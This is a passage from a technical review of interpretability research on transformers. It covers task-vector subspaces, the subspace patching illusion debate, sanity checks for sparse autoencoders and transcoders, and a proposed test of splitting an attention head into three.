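Orthogonal subspaces can also develop gradually. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden tasks, such as rolls of a biased die whose bias the model has to infer. Three major tasks supplied 90 percent of the sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks supplied the rest.

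A model can infer the task by identifying which familiar die best fits the rolls, or by estimating the bias directly from how often each face has come up. The second method also works for new dice. Yan and colleagues found the subspace that represents the major tasks and measured how much of the model's activity on new tasks lay inside it. The share was high early in training, but in models trained on many minor tasks it then fell almost to zero.

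Such a low overlap could be due to chance, so the researchers also intervened on each subspace. The table shows how much of the benefit of context the model lost. A loss of more than 100 percent means the model did worse than with no context.

| Data | Subspace suppressed | Loss on major tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | Major tasks | 211% | 12% |
| Biased dice | New tasks | 4% | 96% |
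| Markov chains | Major tasks | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | New tasks | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | Major tasks | 84% | −1% |
| Linear regression | New tasks | 3% | 85% |

Each mode therefore works almost as well without the other's subspace. This experiment does not establish that the subspaces are orthogonal, because the researchers searched for the second only among directions orthogonal to the first. When removing a subspace, they also subtracted more than the full component along it, which reverses the signal instead of just removing it. Better evidence for orthogonality comes from a separate analysis, in which the subspace for new tasks started inside the major-task subspace and moved until the two overlapped no more than expected by chance.

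Yan and colleagues explain part of this movement. Three task vectors, measured from their average, span only two dimensions, but the bias of a six-sided die has five degrees of freedom. A model that handles any die accurately therefore can't keep its estimate within the major-task subspace. This is why the second mode has to leave that subspace, but the researchers say they cannot explain why it ends up orthogonal to it.

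The model seems to switch to the second mode because it gets too little data on each minor task to memorise it, rather than because it runs short of space. Widening the model from 32 to 512 dimensions only delayed the switch, while giving each minor task a fixed amount of data, however many tasks there were, prevented it over the range tested.

In 11 of 12 pretrained language models, activity on unfamiliar word tasks was also nearly at right angles to the subspace for familiar ones, though the researchers did not intervene on those models. Their small transformers had just two heads per layer. The experiments did not trace which heads wrote to which subspace, so the same two heads could be supplying both modes.

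## Checking that a proposed split is real

Every splitting method returns pieces, even when the component has no separate roles. It makes sense to run the tests below in order, because the first ones are quick and failing one usually makes the rest unnecessary.

| Test | What a failure shows |
|---|---|
| The pieces add up to the original component | The split has lost or added part of the computation |
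| Removing piece A harms task A and spares task B, and the reverse | The tasks share directions, or the pieces miss the ones they use |
| A piece keeps its effect without the directions that can't influence the output | The effect may come from a pathway the model doesn't normally use |
| Random pieces of equal size have less effect | Any piece of that size would do |
| The result holds on ordinary text | The pieces fit only the test prompts |
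| Another training run of the method finds the same pieces | The pieces depend on the random starting point |
| The result holds when one removes several pieces together | The pieces depend on one another |

### Adding up the pieces, then removing them

Any division of the weights passes the first test, as DUNE's random subunits did, though for a neuron the sum is exact only before the nonlinearity. Dictionaries reproduce a component only approximately, and a good reconstruction score is weak evidence for them too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time and some much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each reconstructed 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth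 recovered 43 percent. The recovered features were almost all among the most common, so a dictionary with a good reconstruction score could easily lack a component's rarer roles.

The second test applies the cross-ablation described earlier to the pieces of one component. This table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for two imaginary heads. All the numbers are invented.

| Piece removed | Clean split: task A | Clean split: task B | Shared subspace: task A | Shared subspace: task B |
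|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | 58 | 47 |
| B | 3 | 55 | 49 | 52 |

In the first head, removing either piece lowers performance on its own task by more than 50 points and barely affects the other task. In the second head, removing a task's own piece does only slightly more damage than removing the other task's piece. Task A loses 58 points without its own piece and 49 without task B's.

The second head's roles might still be separable. If the two pieces share some directions, a researcher can remove only the part of A at right angles to B, and then, in a separate test, only the part of B at right angles to A. If each removal harms only the corresponding task, the roles are partly shared but still meet the causal definition of separability.

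Both rows of the table are necessary, since removing piece A might leave the answers on task B unchanged only because B is easy and the model answers it correctly by a wide margin. Log-odds, which measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer, show damage too small to change the answer.

Removing a piece also tests whether it affects the output, not just whether it points in the right direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a toy model with known features, sets one dictionary entry to zero, and compares the change in the matching feature's output with the average change in all the others. An entry can match a true feature's direction almost perfectly but be inactive when that feature is present, in which case removing it would have no effect.

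### How patching can create an effect

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how the subspace patching illusion arises. In this illusion, patching a direction changes a model's answer in the expected way even though the model doesn't use that direction for the task.

Let *n* and *d* be perpendicular directions of length one. The activation along *n* varies with the input, but nothing later in the network responds to it. Later layers do respond to *d*, but the activation along *d* never varies. Suppose the activations for the source and target prompts differ by 2*n*. Patching along $v=(n+d)/\sqrt2$ adds

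$$(v\cdot 2n)\,v=\sqrt2\cdot\frac{n+d}{\sqrt2}=n+d$$

Patching along a combination of *n* and *d* changes the output, but only through the *d* part. Patching along *n* alone would add 2*n*, which has no effect on the output, and patching along *d* alone would add nothing, because the source and target have the same value there. A search for the most effective direction would choose the combination, even though neither direction carries the role.

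Removal has the same weakness. If an activation has a component *c* along *n* and none along *d*, projecting out *v* subtracts $c(n+d)/2$, which also changes the output. Removing a piece of this kind could therefore produce a convincing accuracy drop in the table.

MLP blocks are especially vulnerable. A block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations don't affect its output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names in IOI prompts. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the neurons of that layer's MLP block, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task.

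They then divided each direction into a part that can affect the output and a part that can't, and patched each part separately. In the residual stream, every direction affects some later component, so they counted a direction as ineffective if it does not affect the queries of three name-copying heads. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's log-odds preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 percent means the model on average prefers the wrong name.

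| What the researchers patched | Layer 8 neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only its effective part | 14% | 128% |
| Only its ineffective part | 0% | 14% |

In the residual stream, the effective part produces most of the effect. Among the neurons, removing the part that can't influence the output eliminates most of the effect. Patching the whole block slightly helps the model. The prompts used new names and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the 47 percent. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions exist regardless of what the block has learned.

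The same thing happened with factual knowledge in GPT-2 XL. Small edits to the weights of one MLP block can change a model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is, for example, even when the block is in a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate these edits with a single direction in the layers they examined, but removing the ineffective part of that direction almost eliminated its effect. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the component had the role before it was edited.

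Attention heads are less prone to the MLP version of the problem, because the matrix that turns a head's 64 output numbers into 768 normally gives every direction some effect on the residual stream. But later layers may not use some of those directions in a particular task, so checking a proposed piece of a head requires knowing which components use it.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. Only the third value transmits the input to the output, since the first has no effect on the output and the second is always 0. Patching the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives hidden values of (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5, the same output as patching the third value.

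*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applied the same check to the third value, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and its effective part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so a genuine direction would fail the check.

The effective part produces a fifth of the change only if it is left at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length one, it produces the full change to 5. The effective part of the supposedly illusory direction does too, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects that output. With either scaling, the check fails to pick out the genuine direction in this example. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in their toy network depend on the choice of coordinates,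 and that rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction look like the genuine one. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where hundreds of directions affect the output.

Wu and colleagues also argue more broadly that a representation varies with its inputs, and that this variation can include ineffective directions. They would therefore call the phenomenon a fact about distributed representations. They also doubt that the GPT-2 experiment found anything, because patching the neurons changed the answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. Their own search gave similar results, 4 percent for the neurons and 70 percent for the residual stream.

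Makelov and colleagues argued that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, since three components that each halve the model's preference (measured in log-odds) would change the answer together. Wu and colleagues reply that a percentage can make an effect look larger than it is. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the model behaves almost exactly as before. The experiment is far from that extreme case, because GPT-2 small typically gives the right name odds of about 33 to 1, and a 47 percent reduction in log-odds would lower that to roughly 6 to 1.

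Both sides accept that the residual stream direction represents name order and that the layer 8 neurons normally contribute little. They still dispute whether to describe the neurons as having one direction that varies and another that has an effect, or as having two roles, along $(n+d)/\sqrt2$ and $(n-d)/\sqrt2$, whose effects always cancel. Patching the whole block can't distinguish these descriptions. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is less likely, partly because random weights gave the same result, and their reading seems better. If deleting a whole component leaves performance on a task intact but deleting one piece of it hurts performance, that piece is a poor candidate for a role.

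In the reply, Wu and colleagues also searched each head in layer 8 for name order, and no single head could change the answer. Heads 6 and 10, which mattered most in a search over the whole layer, together changed it less than 20 percent of the time. A piece of one head can therefore carry part of a role and still fail a test that counts only changed answers.

### Comparing a dictionary with known features

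Researchers can build a dictionary by hand for a task they already understand and use it as a benchmark. Makelov, Lange and Nanda did this for IOI in GPT-2 small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). The relevant properties of an IOI prompt are the repeated name, the other name and their order. For each value of each property, such as "the repeated name is John", they averaged a component's activations over the matching prompts and subtracted the overall average. The result is the feature $u_v$ for the value *v*.

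Three such features, one per property, were enough to approximate each activation well. To change a property from *v* to *v′*, the researchers replaced one feature with another:

$$a'=a-u_v+u_{v'}$$

More than 80 percent of the time, the model then made the same prediction as it did with the real activation inserted from a prompt with the new value.

SAEs did worse. In those trained on IOI prompts, editing two to six features could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that isn't repeated. SAEs trained on ordinary text often needed edits to 32 or more features, and some edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. The researchers had not tuned their SAEs exhaustively, and they used early designs on a small 2019 model, so the gap may differ in size for current dictionaries.

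An SAE used to split a head can miss one of two similarly important signals because the other is slightly stronger. The queries of head 10.0 represent both names, and removing either has about the same effect on the model's answer. Yet across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs found many features for the name that isn't repeated but few for the repeated one. Features for the non-repeated name were slightly larger, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs began to find features for the repeated name.

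### Comparing a dictionary with random features

Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on IOI prompts with the output directions fixed at random values. These SAEs were much worse for editing than ordinary SAEs trained on the same prompts, so learning the directions helps. But the SAEs with random directions matched the ones trained on ordinary text.

In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tried similar controls on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In the version that did best, each output direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. On a causal test that changes one fact about a city while preserving others, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE.

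This control is less random than it sounds, because training can still change the directions substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that point. With the output directions completely fixed, the causal score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in a different SAE design the reconstructed variance fell from 85 to 58 percent. But the completely fixed version matched the ordinary SAE, at 0.70, when a single feature had to identify a concept such as a text's language or topic. Among tens of thousands of features, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

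The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the IOI editing test does distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. One reason may be that the IOI test limits an edit to a few features, while the test about cities trains a mask that can change many at once. A test of a split should therefore put the same size limit on each proposed piece and each random piece.

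Another control is to randomise the network's weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights had, in many settings, interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to SAEs for trained models. Easily described features may therefore reflect patterns in the text that survive in an untrained network.

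Trained dictionaries beat random ones on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports a clear advantage in matching biomedical terms, although the random dictionary's features had a different distribution of activity. But a dictionary can beat a random control and still do worse than a simpler method. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares 15 dictionaries with random directions of the same strength. All 15 had a larger causal effect than the random directions, but 13 did worse than a simple baseline, the difference between the average activations in the two conditions. For a head with two roles, the equivalent baseline is the difference between its average outputs on the two tasks.

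### Ordinary text, new training runs and combinations

To check whether a piece does anything besides its proposed role, a researcher can remove it while the model runs on ordinary text and look at the positions where predictions change most. Tests on task prompts can't show these other effects. If a piece supposedly completes acronyms but removing it also harms predictions after commas, either the description is wrong or the piece contains part of another role.

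Retraining the splitting method with a different random seed tests whether the pieces come from the network or from the method. In networks trained to solve physics equations, *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.33 to 0.37 between matched features from different SAE runs, with only 1 to 2 percent of features having a match above 0.7. In the astronomy study, the causal effect of dictionaries with the same size and sparsity varied by up to 18.4 points between seeds, more than the differences one would want to measure. Neither result comes from a language model, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found similar instability in large transcoders. SVD needs no random start, so it is more useful to compare its results across different sets of prompts.

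Removing pieces one at a time can miss dependence between them, for instance when either of two pieces can do the same job. With three pieces, there are only eight combinations of pieces to remove, so it is practical to test them all. With twenty there are more than a million, so larger splits need an adversarial search like the one in VPD.

### Matching the output by a different mechanism

A transcoder can predict a block's output accurately without computing it the way the block does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input:

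$$y_i=\operatorname{ReLU}(x_i)+\operatorname{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned these two features per coordinate. Olah then repeated one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in about 5 percent of the data. The transcoder added a feature that fires on *p* and writes *p*, and rotated the three ordinary features for those coordinates so that they no longer fire on *p*. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three, so training favours memorising the repeated input even though the original network treats it like any other.

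Someone reading roles from this transcoder would conclude that the network has a special role for *p*. Removing the feature from the transcoder would seem to confirm this, because only the output for *p* would get worse. But the network and the transcoder respond differently to small changes in the input. Raising the first coordinate of *p* from 1 to 1.1 changes only the first output of the real network, while the memorised feature changes all three outputs of the transcoder.

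Olah used this difference to correct the transcoder. The Jacobian *J* of a layer records how much each output changes when each input changes a little. Adding the penalty

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$$

to the training loss removed the memorised feature, although some of the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the note as preliminary. An exact match may also be undesirable in a real model, because superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that a transcoder should probably ignore.

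Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong in another way, because their features can write to several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this in a network that computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), with the two XORs in the first layer and the AND in the second. The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly using only first-layer features, which worked as a lookup table from inputs to final answers.

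The sparsity penalty encourages a shortcut in which one feature writes to two layers, replacing two features that each write to one. If the penalty depends on the total length of everything a feature writes, one feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each layer has a penalty of √2, or about 1.4. Two features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a combined penalty of 2. In the resulting description, the neuron in the second layer appears to have no role, but the real network can't produce the right answer without it.

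There is also preliminary evidence from real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Nobody knows the true circuit in those cases, so the ordinary transcoder could be the one that is wrong. It is safest to use a transcoder to propose roles and then run the removal tests on the original network.

### Rebuilding a head from three

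The most direct test of a split is to build the separate parts and see whether they can replace the original. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues proposed this test for the line width head. They would look for weights for three attention heads, one each for newlines, years and long words, that together reproduce the original head's output.

Each new head must perform only its own behaviour, and deleting it must leave the other two behaviours intact. Matching the original head's output would not be enough, because three copies of that head, each with its output divided by three, would also match it exactly. The head for years should also reproduce the unexplained cut-off at 1986.

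Because of softmax, an idle head must still attend somewhere, so each new head needs a token from which it copies nothing. Softmax also makes roles within one head compete for attention. Splitting the head removes this competition, so when two triggers occur together, each role could have a larger effect than it did in the shared head. This should rarely matter for the line width head, because its behaviours start from different tokens and softmax applies separately to each of them. It would matter more for L1H1, the head that combines a preference for recent tokens with one for punctuation, because both preferences affect the same token's attention.

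Luger and colleagues suggest ignoring superposition at first, so even if a test succeeds, part of each role could be in other heads. They hope to eventually have a procedure that splits any head automatically.

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published an attempt at this test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is the closest later work, but its subcomponents usually span several heads, so they can't replace the parts of a single head without modification.
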